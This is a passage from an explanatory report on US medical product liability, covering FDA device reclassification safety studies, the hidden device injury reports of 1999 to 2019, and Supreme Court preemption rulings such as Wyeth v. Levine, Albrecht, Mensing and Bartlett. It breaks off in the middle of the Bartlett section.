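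The safety results differed between the two moves. For devices that moved from class III to class II, Rogers found no consistent, statistically significant rise in deaths, hospitalizations or life-threatening events, but his preferred comparison suggests a rise in hospitalizations large enough to matter. Because many more products were on the market, reports of these events could have risen even if each device was as safe as before. Rogers could not check this because he could link only three of the 12 device types to records of how often doctors used them.

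For devices that moved from class II to class I, reported hospitalizations fell by 61% to 71%. Deaths seem to have fallen too, but that estimate rests on very few cases because these device types had averaged only one reported death every five years. For 15 of the types, Rogers could calculate serious events per medical procedure, and the improvement was slightly larger. This rate is better evidence than the severity share in the study of litigation because it adjusts for use.

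Rogers thinks that liability explains much of the improvement. In his account, a company with a class II device could defend itself in court by pointing to its compliance with FDA requirements. It lost that protection when the device moved to class I, so it had more reason to prevent injuries. Two further results fit this account:

- Safety improved most at large companies, which have assets to lose. A small company can escape a large judgment by going bankrupt, so the threat of a suit influences it less.
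- When the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices in 2015, safety did not change. Manufacturers of those devices had no such protection to lose, because it had already disappeared.

The dates weaken this account. The FDA moved many of the class II devices in 1998, two years after *Lohr*, when their manufacturers had already lost much of their protection against suits. The manufacturers could still tell a jury that they had followed federal rules, but that is a much weaker defense than preemption. Causes other than liability may therefore explain some of the improvement.

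Rogers found that reclassification had better safety results for older device types, probably because engineers already knew how they tended to fail. He estimated that the safety effects broke even at about 30 years on the market for a move from class III to class II, and about 63 years for a move from class II to class I. The FDA also chose to reclassify devices that it considered relatively safe for their class, so we cannot use these results to predict what would happen if it stopped reviewing new heart valves and relied on lawsuits.

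### Did Riegel make devices less safe?

Researchers have some evidence that *Riegel* reduced suits over PMA devices, and some evidence that devices introduced during and after suits had fewer serious reports. One could infer from these results that the ruling made PMA devices less safe, but none of these studies tested that.

Even if the estimates are right, the argument predicts an effect too small to notice in such noisy data. *Riegel* lowered the yearly chance of mass litigation by about 3 percentage points, and litigation lowered the share of reports that were serious by 21 points for devices introduced while it was under way. Multiplying the two gives an average rise of about 0.7 points in that share. Using the 47-point figure for devices introduced after litigation gives about 1.5 points.

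This estimate could be much too low because it counts only companies that patients sued. Most deterrence should come from the threat of a suit, which leads a company to test a design more thoroughly before anyone is hurt. *Riegel* weakened that threat for every manufacturer of a PMA device. The increase in approvals suggests manufacturers noticed, but researchers have not measured whether they also became less careful.

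The calculation could also be too high. The safety estimates combine PMA devices with 510(k) devices, and lawsuits may do more to improve 510(k) devices because the FDA reviews them less thoroughly. The FDA's review of a PMA device may already have caught the design faults that would have led to lawsuits. Companies could also still be sued after *Riegel* for departing from the approved design, so some of the pressure on manufacturing quality remained.

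The results on reclassified devices do not settle the matter either, because the FDA relaxed its review of those devices while patients could still sue, whereas *Riegel* left the review in place and barred most suits. Even if lawsuits can make up for weaker regulation of ventilator tubing, strong regulation may not make up for the loss of lawsuits over defibrillator leads. Rogers does give a reason to worry about removing regulation and lawsuits at the same time, since he attributes the safety of lightly regulated products largely to the fear of being sued.

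A direct test would compare injuries per patient before and after 2008, for PMA devices and for high-risk 510(k) devices. It would need to track devices launched after the ruling separately, because *Riegel* could not change the design of implants that patients already had. Galasso and Luo explain that this is difficult because commercial sales data usually cover only five to seven years of their study period, and only some devices. Rogers used insurance claims from 1996 to 2013, which includes the ruling, but he matched devices only to outpatient procedures, and surgeons implant many of the highest-risk devices during hospital stays. Claims from hospital stays in the same years might be enough for a first attempt.

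## Device injury reports kept from the public, 1999 to 2019

For about 20 years, the FDA kept millions of reports of device injuries and malfunctions out of its public database. The agency had more reports than its staff could read, so it let some manufacturers send summaries, which it did not publish. Doctors, researchers and injured patients therefore could not see them. Preemption did not cause this, but a federal ceiling can make the same problem more serious by leaving one agency as the main holder of information about harm.

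### How a device injury normally becomes public

Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain device injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. Doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The agency removes trade secrets and anything that identifies the patient or the person reporting, then posts the rest in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives more than two million reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

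Individually, these adverse event reports are weak evidence. Some are wrong or incomplete, and if a hospital, a distributor, the manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the database will contain four records of it. Even so, *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), calls such reports the best available source of information on device safety.

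### Why the FDA accepted summaries

Federal rules have required a separate report for each event since 1984. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, the March 2019 investigation that exposed the summary program, reports that scandals over unreported problems led to criminal penalties for device companies. The FDA then began receiving thousands of reports a month and had about 15 people to review them. Larry Kessler, an FDA official at the time, said many were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing".

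Kessler proposed a solution to the agency's lawyers and to manufacturers. Under Alternative Summary Reporting, a company could get an exemption that let it report problems the FDA already knew well in periodic spreadsheets instead of individual reports. Reviewers could then look for new problems or sudden increases. The FDA told the makers of 12 device types about the program in 1997, and the first summaries arrived in late 1999.

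The program eventually covered 102 device types and took in 5.8 million reports, by Galasso and Luo's count. MAUDE, the public database, received 8.2 million over the same period, so about 41% of the reports sent to the FDA were missing from it.

The FDA explained that the summaries were in a format MAUDE could not accept. Kessler said the agency had published the list of exempt devices at the start, when there were only a few. By 2019 the agency would not give reporters a complete list. Robert Califf, who was the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the program. People who knew about it could file a freedom of information request, but a response could take up to two years.

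The FDA began to make the program public in 2017, when it required companies to file a public report stating how many events each summary contained. After the March 2019 investigation, Commissioner Scott Gottlieb first said he had no immediate plans to release the older data, then promised to release it. In June the agency ended the program and posted the files.

Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, defended the program in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* as a way to free reviewers to look for new dangers. That is a good reason to accept summaries, but not to keep them secret. The FDA's replacement program also lets manufacturers summarize malfunctions, though not deaths or serious injuries, and publishes the summaries in MAUDE, a public database. The agency could probably have published much of this information from the beginning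 and still saved its staff most of the work.

### What doctors could not see

The public record was misleading about surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing about the problem. He then surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

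The FDA had the stapler reports all along. In 2004, one of its officials, Lori Brown, published a paper that counted more than 5,100 of them from the program's first 28 months. But the agency had held the data for 18 years by the time it began its review of stapler safety, after the 2019 investigation. In 2021 it moved staplers into a class with stricter oversight. Publicity from the investigation seems to have prompted both steps.

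The reports do not show how often staplers fail, because we do not know how many operations used them. Surgeons' errors caused some of the harm. After the release, the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, ranked misuse of staplers as the year's top technology hazard. It noted that most of the reports had not been public before.

Injuries and deaths made up 39% of the hidden reports, slightly more than in MAUDE. Companies were not supposed to include deaths, except for some linked to certain older heart valves. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that the files nevertheless contained 176 deaths, about a third of them outside that exception. Pharm3r, a medical data firm, found that 44% of the devices in the hidden data were implants, compared with 10% in MAUDE (KFF Health News, *Medical Device Failures Brought To Light Now Bolster Lawsuits And Research*).

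### Public reports predict lawsuits and hidden ones do not

Galasso and Luo could examine where plaintiffs' lawyers get their information because some reports were public and others were not. For each company, device type and year in their data on leading manufacturers, they compared the chance of facing mass litigation with the total number of reports received and the number hidden from the public. An additional 1,000 reports in total was associated with a 0.4 percentage point higher chance of litigation, and an additional 1,000 hidden reports with a 0.4 percentage point lower chance.

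The second result seems to suggest that hidden reports protected companies from lawsuits, but hidden reports also count toward the total, so both estimates apply to them. With reports measured in thousands, the change in the chance of litigation, in percentage points, is:

0.4 × (public + hidden) − 0.4 × hidden = 0.4 × public

If a company received 1,000 more public reports about a device, its predicted chance of litigation that year would be 0.4 percentage points higher. That increase is as large as the average chance across all companies and devices, which was 0.4%. If the same 1,000 reports went into the hidden database instead, the predicted chance would not change.

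The obvious explanation is that lawyers use MAUDE to decide which devices to sue over. The economists quote a 2007 trade article on plaintiffs' lawyers searching FDA databases for injury reports. The finding complicates the idea that lawsuits can make up for a regulator's failures. Discovery can uncover documents that the agency never saw, but lawyers' decisions to begin mass litigation seem to depend partly on what the agency publishes. If the agency stops publishing injury reports, some suits may never be filed, even where no law preempts them.

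The pattern may have another explanation. The program was meant for familiar problems, so the hidden reports may have described events that gave patients less reason to sue. Companies did use the program less when a device had more deaths and injuries. The economists partly address this by looking at which companies were likely to know about the program because they had sold one of the first 12 device types in the late 1990s. Having sold one of those devices also helped predict litigation, and it does not depend on which events a company chose to put in its summaries.

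Lawsuits may also lead to public reports, because news of a suit prompts other patients to report their injuries. This could create the same pattern even if lawyers never looked at MAUDE, and the estimates don't rule it out. The result applies only to mass litigation. Individual patients did sue over staplers while the reports were hidden, often because the surgeon had seen the stapler fail.

Even those patients might have acted differently with more information. Lorraine Bonner, a retired doctor in California, alleged that surgical staples in her colon had leaked. She decided to go ahead with a lawsuit after reading about the hidden reports and learning that others had been hurt.

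### Suing over reports that a company never filed

Patients have also sued manufacturers for failing to send reports to the FDA at all. Federal courts disagree on these failure-to-report claims, which matter most for PMA devices because *Riegel* bars most other claims. A patient has to prove that the missing reports would have reached her doctor, which is harder if the FDA would not have published them.

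Whether an injured patient can sue depends on state law as well as federal preemption. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over a pain pump, reasoning that Arizona's duty to warn could include reporting to the FDA. Five years later, in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, the Arizona Supreme Court ruled that it did not. Without a matching state duty, there was no parallel claim, so federal law preempted the suit.

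An FDA exemption can also defeat a failure-to-report claim. In Bonner's case, the stapler maker Covidien responded that the FDA had invited it to file summaries in 2001. Allergan gave a similar answer when investors sued over its unpublished breast implant reports. A patient with a PMA implant needs to show that the manufacturer broke a federal rule, which is hard if the company was following an exemption. Preemption could therefore make the consequences of the hidden database worse for these patients, although it did not create the database.

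The largest dispute of this kind concerned Essure, a permanent form of birth control in which a doctor placed two small metal coils in the fallopian tubes. The FDA approved it through PMA in 2002, and Bayer bought its manufacturer, Conceptus, in 2013. Thousands of women later complained of chronic pain, bleeding, and coils that had moved or pierced an organ. They alleged that Conceptus had withheld many injury complaints from the FDA. In an inspection that ended in January 2011, the FDA had found that the company failed to report some serious injuries on time.

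Courts divided over failure-to-report claims in 2016. A federal judge in Pennsylvania let one proceed in *McLaughlin v. Bayer*, and a California state court handling a large group of the cases also allowed such claims. A federal judge in Connecticut dismissed a similar claim in *Norman v. Bayer* because Connecticut law did not require manufacturers to report to the FDA.

Meanwhile, the FDA gradually restricted Essure. In 2016 it ordered a new study and called for a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. In April 2018 it limited sales to doctors who agreed to review and sign a checklist of risks with each patient. Bayer stopped selling Essure in the United States at the end of that year, citing falling demand. In August 2020, without admitting fault, Bayer agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle roughly 90% of nearly 39,000 claims, an average of about $46,000 per settled claim.

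The settlement suggests that a failure-to-report claim can be worth a great deal even when most other claims are preempted. It is less clear whether the lawsuits made women safer. Patients had organized online and sent their own reports to the FDA, which held a public meeting on Essure in September 2015, before the main court rulings. Most of the women settled, so no jury decided in their cases whether the missing reports would have changed their doctors' advice.

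### Does fear of lawsuits discourage reporting?

If public reports lead to lawsuits, companies have a reason to report less. A manufacturer might decide that a borderline injury was not serious enough to count, or that the surgeon was to blame. A confidential system might give the regulator a fuller picture, though the public would know less. Galasso and Luo treat whether it would as an open question, and note that European regulators collect a growing number of device reports but refuse to publish them.

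American law keeps the reports public but includes protections meant to reduce the fear of reporting. Under 21 U.S.C. § 360i, private parties generally cannot use a report from a hospital or its staff in a civil suit unless whoever made it knew it was false. Under FDA rules, a manufacturer's report is not an admission that its device caused the injury, and the identity of people who report voluntarily is protected. But lawyers can still use a report to find a promising case, so these rules probably reassure hospitals more than manufacturers.

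The end of the summary program offers a little evidence on how companies respond to publicity. Medtronic, which owns Covidien, filed about 1,000 public reports on surgical staples in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018, after its exemption had ended. The company kept reporting when its reports became public, but we would need the number of hidden staple reports from 2015 to know whether its total reporting fell. Industry insiders told the economists that companies had used the program to save work, and that few had used it to hide serious injuries. The insiders had an interest in saying so, but companies did use the program less for devices with more serious events, which is consistent with their account.

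Failure-to-report claims, however, give companies a reason to report injuries, since in some states they may also be sued for not reporting them. Lawsuits can also bring injuries to the FDA's attention. In 2017, eight makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, sent the agency nearly 12,000 injury reports under a special exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits. The public could see very little of the information in these reports, according to KFF Health News. One summary covered as many as 1,175 injuries but would have looked like a single injury in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports. The FDA had stopped accepting these mesh summaries by late 2019, though it still accepted summaries of deaths from some patient registries.

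### Horvath on the information that courts cut off

Horvath (2026), in *Medical Device Dangers*, argues that courts are also responsible for how little we know about device risks. Companies have little reason to pay for studies that might hurt their sales, so either the FDA or the threat of lawsuits must make them. He would accept fewer lawsuits where the FDA demands good evidence and wants more where it does not. On this view, *Riegel* makes some sense for new PMA devices, which usually need clinical trials, and *Lohr* makes some sense for 510(k) devices, which usually do not.

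His main objection to device preemption concerns modified PMA devices. Between 1976 and July 2025, the FDA approved 1,400 original PMA applications and more than 53,000 supplements, which cover changes to already-approved devices. Fewer than 1% of the supplements since 2000 went through the only route that routinely requires substantial clinical data. A device can change dozens of times this way and keep the same protection from lawsuits. The Sprint Fidelis leads, which the FDA approved as a supplement, fit his argument well.

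Horvath also blames comment k, a doctrine from a 1965 guide to tort law that many state courts follow. It shields some useful products that cannot be made completely safe, such as the rabies vaccine. He examined about 200 decisions since 2000 on whether it also covers medical devices. When judges ruled on this at the start of a case, those who applied the doctrine broadly to devices let 2 of 48 design claims continue, while those who applied it narrowly let 17 of 19 continue. Most of the claims that ended at that stage involved 510(k) devices, the group that *Lohr* left open to suit.

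The contrast is partly by design, because the shield is meant to defeat such claims. The figures also don't show what discovery would have found, or how many of these patients could still sue for negligence. But they show that state courts' own doctrines can end a case before the company has to hand over its documents. Many patients would still face that barrier even if Congress repealed device preemption.

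## Wyeth v. Levine: brand-name drugs stay open to suit

Unlike the medical device law, the law on prescription drugs has no preemption clause, so federal law can bar a suit over a drug's warnings only by implication. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the FDA's approval of a drug label did not conflict with a jury's verdict that the label was inadequate. Patients who take brand-name drugs can therefore still sue over the warnings, though the Court later reached the opposite result for generics.

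### The injection and the verdict

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in Vermont with a migraine on April 7, 2000. The staff injected Phenergan, Wyeth's brand-name nausea drug, into a muscle. She came back later that day, still ill, and a physician assistant gave her a second dose by "IV push", an injection directly into a vein. Some of the drug reached an artery, where Phenergan causes gangrene. Doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm.

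The clinic could have used an IV drip, in which the drug runs slowly into the vein with saline. Saline does not flow properly if the needle is in an artery, so the staff would probably have noticed the mistake in time. Trial evidence showed that a drip removes nearly all the risk, while even a careful clinician using IV push will sometimes hit an artery. The label warned of gangrene and said that injecting into a running IV line was usually preferable, but in the majority's view it did not specifically warn about IV push.

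Levine settled with the clinic and sued Wyeth. She presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections. The jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the judge reduced because of the settlement.

### Warnings that a company can add first

The FDA approves the exact text of a drug's label, and a company usually needs permission to change it. But under the "changes being effected" rule, a company with new evidence of a risk can add or strengthen a warning as soon as it applies to the FDA, which may later reject the change. New evidence includes a new analysis of old data, so Wyeth could have reviewed the amputation cases as they accumulated and warned doctors about IV push. The Court concluded that Wyeth could have obeyed both Vermont and federal law.

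A similar FDA rule did not help the Sprint Fidelis patients, because the device law has a preemption clause. Federal law has no such clause for prescription drugs, so Wyeth's freedom to strengthen its warning was enough to defeat its argument that it could not obey both federal and state law.

The majority also stressed that the manufacturer is responsible for its label as long as it sells the drug. Until 2007 the FDA could not order a company to change a label after approval. When Congress granted that power, it left out a Senate provision that would have required the FDA to approve every label change in advance.

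### The FDA's 2006 preamble

Wyeth also argued that verdicts like Levine's obstructed the FDA's work. It relied mainly on the preamble (the explanation an agency publishes with a new regulation) to a 2006 FDA rule on label formats. There the FDA declared that its approval of a label set both the minimum and the maximum standard, and that failure-to-warn suits threatened its role as the expert regulator.

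The Court gave this statement no weight. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2000, it said the rule would not preempt state law, so states had no chance to comment on the new position. For decades the FDA had also treated lawsuits as a useful addition to its work, and it did not explain what had changed. A 2008 congressional staff report found that the agency's lawyers had overridden warnings from its scientists and career officials, who doubted that drug approval could keep labels accurate and up to date.

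An agency can still preempt state law through a regulation that has legal force. Justice Breyer, who joined the majority, suggested that the FDA could study where lawsuits help or hurt and issue specific rules that limit what states can require on some labels.

### Alito's dissent

Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia, thought the jury had overruled a deliberate FDA decision. FDA officials had discussed IV push with Wyeth in 1975, when they knew of five amputations. The next year, an advisory committee recommended a stronger warning but not a ban. The FDA had also stopped all intravenous use of a similar drug around 1970 while continuing to allow it for Phenergan. Alito doubted that another warning would have helped Levine, since the assistant had given a double dose at a spot inside the elbow known to be risky and had kept going when Levine complained of burning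 pain.

Justice Alito makes a good case that the FDA knew about the danger, but not that it would have refused a stronger warning. In 1987 the FDA proposed a sentence about the advantage of a running IV line. Wyeth submitted a revised label in 1988 and heard nothing until 1996, when the FDA told it to keep the existing wording. The government conceded that the FDA seemed to have rejected the revision over formatting. Alito's account also gives some support to the other side, because it includes a 1975 statement by an FDA official that malpractice suits had prompted the agency's concern.

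Alito also repeated the objection from *Riegel* that juries see only the injured patient. He listed 20 cancer drugs that can destroy tissue if they leak from a vein. Only two of their labels prohibited IV push, presumably because the FDA thought the benefits justified the risk. A jury might well disagree after meeting someone who had lost an arm. But the verdict for Levine did not require Wyeth to prohibit IV push, and the majority did not decide whether a state could require that.

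### Merck v. Albrecht and "clear evidence"

The majority in *Wyeth* made an exception for cases with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the warning. Lower courts disagreed about what this phrase meant until the Supreme Court defined it in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019).

More than 500 patients had sued over Fosamax, Merck's drug for osteoporosis. Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone, which may also stop tiny cracks from healing. In rare cases the thigh bone then breaks with little force; one woman's leg gave way as she turned to unlock her front door.

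Merck asked the FDA in 2008 for permission to warn about these breaks. The FDA let Merck list them as a reported side effect but rejected a longer warning about "stress fractures", saying the term might not describe the breaks doctors were seeing. The FDA invited Merck to correct the application, but Merck withdrew it. Merck added a fuller warning in 2011, after the FDA ordered one.

Under *Albrecht*, a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve one. The FDA must have acted under authority that Congress gave it, for example by issuing a regulation or formally rejecting a label. All nine justices agreed that a judge, not a jury, should decide whether this happened, because judges have more experience interpreting agency decisions.

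People on both sides found something to like in the ruling. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* (2019) called it a "strategic win for drug manufacturers" because it took the preemption question away from juries. Public Citizen's *Supreme Court strongly reaffirms 2009 no-preemption decision in Wyeth v. Levine* predicted that preemption would rarely stop patients from suing over a drug's warnings. The test gives drug companies a reason to disclose risks, since a company that wants protection has to send the FDA its evidence and ask for the warning. Under *Riegel*, by contrast, a device company gets most of its protection from the original approval.

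Justice Alito, writing for three justices, agreed that judges, not juries, should decide preemption, but thought the majority's description of the test might mislead lower courts. Since 2007 the FDA has had a duty to act when it learns of a risk that belongs on a label. He reasoned that if the agency studies a risk and does nothing, it has decided against a warning. That inference is fair when the FDA has clearly studied the risk, as it had with Fosamax. But about 11,000 drugs were on the market in 2009, and the FDA may often take no action because it has not studied the risk.

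### How courts have applied the test

The Fosamax case went back to the lower courts, and in 2022 a federal district judge again ruled for Merck. She found that Merck had fully informed the FDA of the risk, partly in a 30-page safety update (Washington Legal Foundation, 2022). The Third Circuit reversed her in September 2024. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the appeals court could not tell whether the FDA had doubted the science or only disliked the term "stress fractures". The law firm Rieders Travis quotes the court as calling it "a close case", in which the strong presumption against preemption would probably be decisive.

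The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in June 2025. This revived 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025). The courts did not settle whether the FDA's letter barred the suits until seventeen years after Merck's application, which shows that a test that depends on the meaning of one letter can be very slow even if it is fair to both sides.

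Drug companies sometimes win. In 2023 the First Circuit held that federal law barred claims that Zofran, another nausea drug, should have carried a warning about birth defects, because the FDA had reviewed the evidence and rejected such a warning. Companies can also win by showing that they had no new evidence and so could not have changed the label themselves. In 2019 the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of suits over the blood thinner Eliquis on that ground.

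Suits over a brand-name drug's design are less certain to survive preemption. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts generally find these claims preempted if the company would have had to change the drug after approval. Courts disagree about claims that the company should have developed a safer drug in the first place. The Sixth Circuit rejected such a claim because nobody could know whether the FDA would have approved the alternative, while some trial courts elsewhere have let similar claims proceed.

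Courts have also disagreed about whether states can restrict FDA-approved drugs. A federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning a newly approved opioid, reasoning that the ban undermined the FDA's power to make drugs available. But the Fourth Circuit allowed West Virginia to apply its abortion ban to mifepristone because FDA approval did not guarantee nationwide access to it.

*Durnell* relied on a preemption clause that the drug law lacks, so it does not directly change any of this. But all five justices who joined the *Wyeth* majority opinion have left the Court, and Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote *Durnell*, joined Alito's opinion in *Albrecht*. The current Court could well read the exception more favorably to manufacturers.

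### Do lawsuits cause too many warnings?

Critics of *Wyeth* worry that companies will protect themselves by warning about everything. John Calfee, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, and several other economists made this case in a brief supporting Wyeth. Richard Epstein, a law professor, had made a similar argument in *Why the FDA Must Preempt Tort Litigation* (2006). They argued that the FDA is already too cautious, because the public blames it more for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one, and that lawsuits add to the pressure for caution.

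Suppose a bone drug prevents 200 hip fractures and causes five thigh fractures for every 10,000 women who take it. If an alarming warning leads 1,000 of them to stop, about 20 more will break a hip, while the warning will prevent less than one thigh fracture. The women with broken hips are unlikely to sue over the warning, since none can know that the drug would have prevented her fracture. The FDA shares this concern, and its rules rank risks by how serious and likely they are, partly to "prevent overwarning" that would hide the important ones.

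Drug labels are crowded. Duke, Friedlin and Ryan (2011) found in *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* that the average label listed about 70 side effects. They did not test how many were listed because of lawsuits.

Warnings can also discourage people from getting treatment. Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, estimated that antidepressant use among adolescents fell by 31% after the FDA warned that the drugs might increase suicidal thoughts. Drug poisonings, which they used as a rough measure of suicide attempts and which critics disputed as a measure, rose by 22%, but completed suicides did not change. The study supports the worry about overwarning but does not show that lawsuits cause it, since these warnings came from the FDA.

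The history of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is stronger evidence that lawsuits can do harm. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1983 after many suits claimed that it caused birth defects, although research did not support the claim. American women then had no approved drug for morning sickness until 2013, when the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients under a new name. Better warnings would not have solved this problem, because patients were suing over harm the drug had not caused.

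### What the Vioxx documents added

Supporters of lawsuits answer that patients' lawyers find risks the FDA has missed. In *The Role of Litigation in Defining Drug Risks*, Kesselheim and Avorn (2007) described several drugs for which lawsuits had produced new data or better analysis of old data. Kessler, a former head of the FDA, and Vladeck argued in *A Critical Examination of the FDA's Efforts To Preempt Failure-To-Warn Claims* (2008) that lawsuits can do this because the FDA reviews a drug before most patients have taken it and has few people to watch it afterwards. The company, by contrast, receives reports of harm, and a court can force it to hand over its files. Case studies can show that lawsuits sometimes reveal risks, but not how often they do so or how often they raise false alarms, as with Bendectin.

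Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that went on sale in 1999, is the best-known example. A large trial in 2000 found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart. In 2002, the FDA approved a label that described the result. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another of its trials found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo.

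Most of the lawsuits came after Merck withdrew Vioxx, so they did not take it off the market, but they did show more of what the company had known. In 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine* reported that its article on the 2000 trial had left out three heart attacks and that, according to a memo obtained through the litigation, at least two of the article's authors had known about them before publication. The FDA already had data on all three, so the memo did not reveal a risk that the agency had missed.

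In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease or Cognitive Impairment*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) found that Merck reported a smaller difference in deaths to the FDA than its internal analysis had shown. In April 2001 that analysis of two trials counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients taking Vioxx (rofecoxib) and 12 among 1,078 taking a placebo. Merck's report to the FDA that July used a different method and gave 29 and 17 deaths. The death rate on Vioxx was nearly three times the placebo rate in the internal analysis and about 1.7 times in the July report. Psaty and Kronmal had advised patients' lawyers, and Merck disputed their criticism. Still, the FDA did not receive the internal analysis promptly, and the public learned of it through the lawsuits.

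### Labels and drug supply after 2009

Very little data exists on how *Wyeth* affected drug labels or the supply of drugs, partly because the ruling mostly preserved existing law. Patients had been suing drug companies for decades, and the FDA had claimed broad preemption only since 2006. Congress also expanded the FDA's power over labels in 2007, so a change in warnings around 2009 could have resulted from either the ruling or the new powers.

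In September 2009 the FDA ordered a boxed warning on Phenergan's label about gangrene from injections. In 2023 it required labels to tell clinicians to dilute the drug and infuse it slowly if they had to give it by vein. The FDA came to share much of Levine's view of the risk, though we don't know whether her case influenced the agency.

The FDA's drug center approved more novel drugs after the Wyeth decision, averaging 22 a year from 2005 to 2009 and 44 a year from 2015 to 2019. New science and faster review programs probably explain much of the increase, and lawsuits could still have kept some drugs off the market. The FDA counted 157 drug shortages in 2009 and 251 in 2011, but many involved generic injections, and the agency mainly blamed manufacturing problems.

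### Sharkey's proposal

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, proposed a middle course in *Products Liability Preemption* (2008). Courts would check the FDA's records from the time to see whether it had considered the risk in the lawsuit. The FDA's decision would preempt the claim if the agency had weighed the evidence and decided against a warning, but the suit could go ahead if it had never looked closely. Courts could ask the agency for its views, but would check them against the records.

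*Albrecht* comes close to Sharkey's approach but requires a more formal refusal. In the Fosamax case, the FDA told the Supreme Court that it had decided against a warning before October 2010, and its earlier messages to Merck partly supported that account. The Third Circuit thought the trial judge had relied too heavily on those informal messages and on the FDA's brief, but under Sharkey's approach they might have been enough to bar the suits.

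Her proposal would protect an agency's expert decisions without protecting its neglect. No general rule for or against preemption can do that. Cases would still be hard, because the justices in *Wyeth* read the same FDA file and disagreed about whether the agency had considered IV push. An FDA decision may also become outdated as injuries accumulate.

Vioxx shows another difficulty with Sharkey's test. When the FDA considered deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, it had Merck's July report but not the internal analysis. A judge who looked only at the agency's records could have concluded that the FDA had weighed the risk properly. To apply the test well, courts would need to let patients see the company's files before deciding whether federal law bars the suit.

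## Generic drugs: the same pill without the maker's liability

Patients who take a brand-name drug can sue the manufacturer over its warnings, but patients who take a generic copy usually cannot. The Supreme Court created this difference in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), two years after *Wyeth*, and extended it in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013). The two versions have the same active ingredient and label, so they are the closest thing in this history to a controlled comparison of liability with immunity.

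### The duty of sameness

In 1984 Congress made it much cheaper to bring a generic drug to market. Under the Hatch-Waxman Amendments, a generic company does not have to repeat the original drug's clinical trials. It must show the FDA that its version has the same active ingredient, strength and dosage form, and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. It must also use the same label.

Under the "duty of sameness," as the FDA interprets its rules, a generic drug's label must match the brand-name drug's label for as long as the generic is on sale. Unlike a brand-name company, a generic company cannot strengthen a warning on its own and has to wait until the brand's label changes or the FDA tells it to act. It also cannot write to doctors about a new risk, because the FDA treats such letters as part of the label.

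Generic companies must still review reports of harm from any source and send the FDA serious, unexpected ones within 15 days. According to the FDA, a generic company that thinks the label is inadequate must also ask the agency to change it for every version of the drug.

### Mensing: the pharmacist's substitution

Metoclopramide, sold as Reglan, speeds food through the digestive system. Patients who take it for several years can develop tardive dyskinesia, an often irreversible disorder that causes uncontrollable movements. Studies have found the disorder in up to 29% of these patients. From 1985 the label mentioned the disorder and did not recommend treatment beyond 12 weeks. The FDA approved a firmer limit in 2004 and ordered a boxed warning in 2009.

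Doctors prescribed Reglan to Gladys Mensing in 2001 and Julie Demahy in 2002. Their pharmacists gave them generic metoclopramide, as state law allowed, and both women developed tardive dyskinesia after several years. They sued the generic manufacturers for failing to warn them, and two federal appeals courts let the suits go ahead.

The Supreme Court reversed both rulings, 5–4. Justice Thomas reasoned that state law required a safer label while federal law barred the companies from changing theirs. The women argued that the companies could have asked the FDA for help. Thomas called this "a fair argument" but rejected it, because the test was whether a company could "independently" do what state law required. A request would only have started a chain of decisions by the FDA and the brand-name company. The federal government had supported the women, but the majority ruled against them, relying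 on the FDA's reading of its own labeling rules.

Thomas conceded that, from the women's perspective, the difference from *Wyeth* "makes little sense", but thought only Congress or the FDA could remove it. He also argued that courts should not strain to reconcile state law with federal law, which would have reversed the presumption against preemption. Justice Kennedy did not join that part of the opinion, so it had only four votes.

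Justice Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Kagan, would have required generic companies to prove that the FDA would have refused a stronger warning. A company could still have won by showing that the FDA had rejected its proposal, had not answered it before the patient's injury, or had already considered the evidence and left the label unchanged. Courts would have had to guess how both the FDA and the brand-name company would have responded to a request, which is harder than what *Wyeth* requires. But her rule would have given generic companies a reason to take their concerns to the FDA, while the majority's rule protects them from these suits whether or not they ask for a better warning.

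### Bartlett: suits over the drug itself

In December 2004 Karen Bartlett's doctor prescribed Clinoril, a pain reliever, for her shoulder. Her pharmacist gave her Mutual Pharmaceutical's generic version, sulindac. She developed a rare reaction that destroyed more than 60% of her skin or left it with open wounds. She spent months in a medically induced coma and is now nearly blind.

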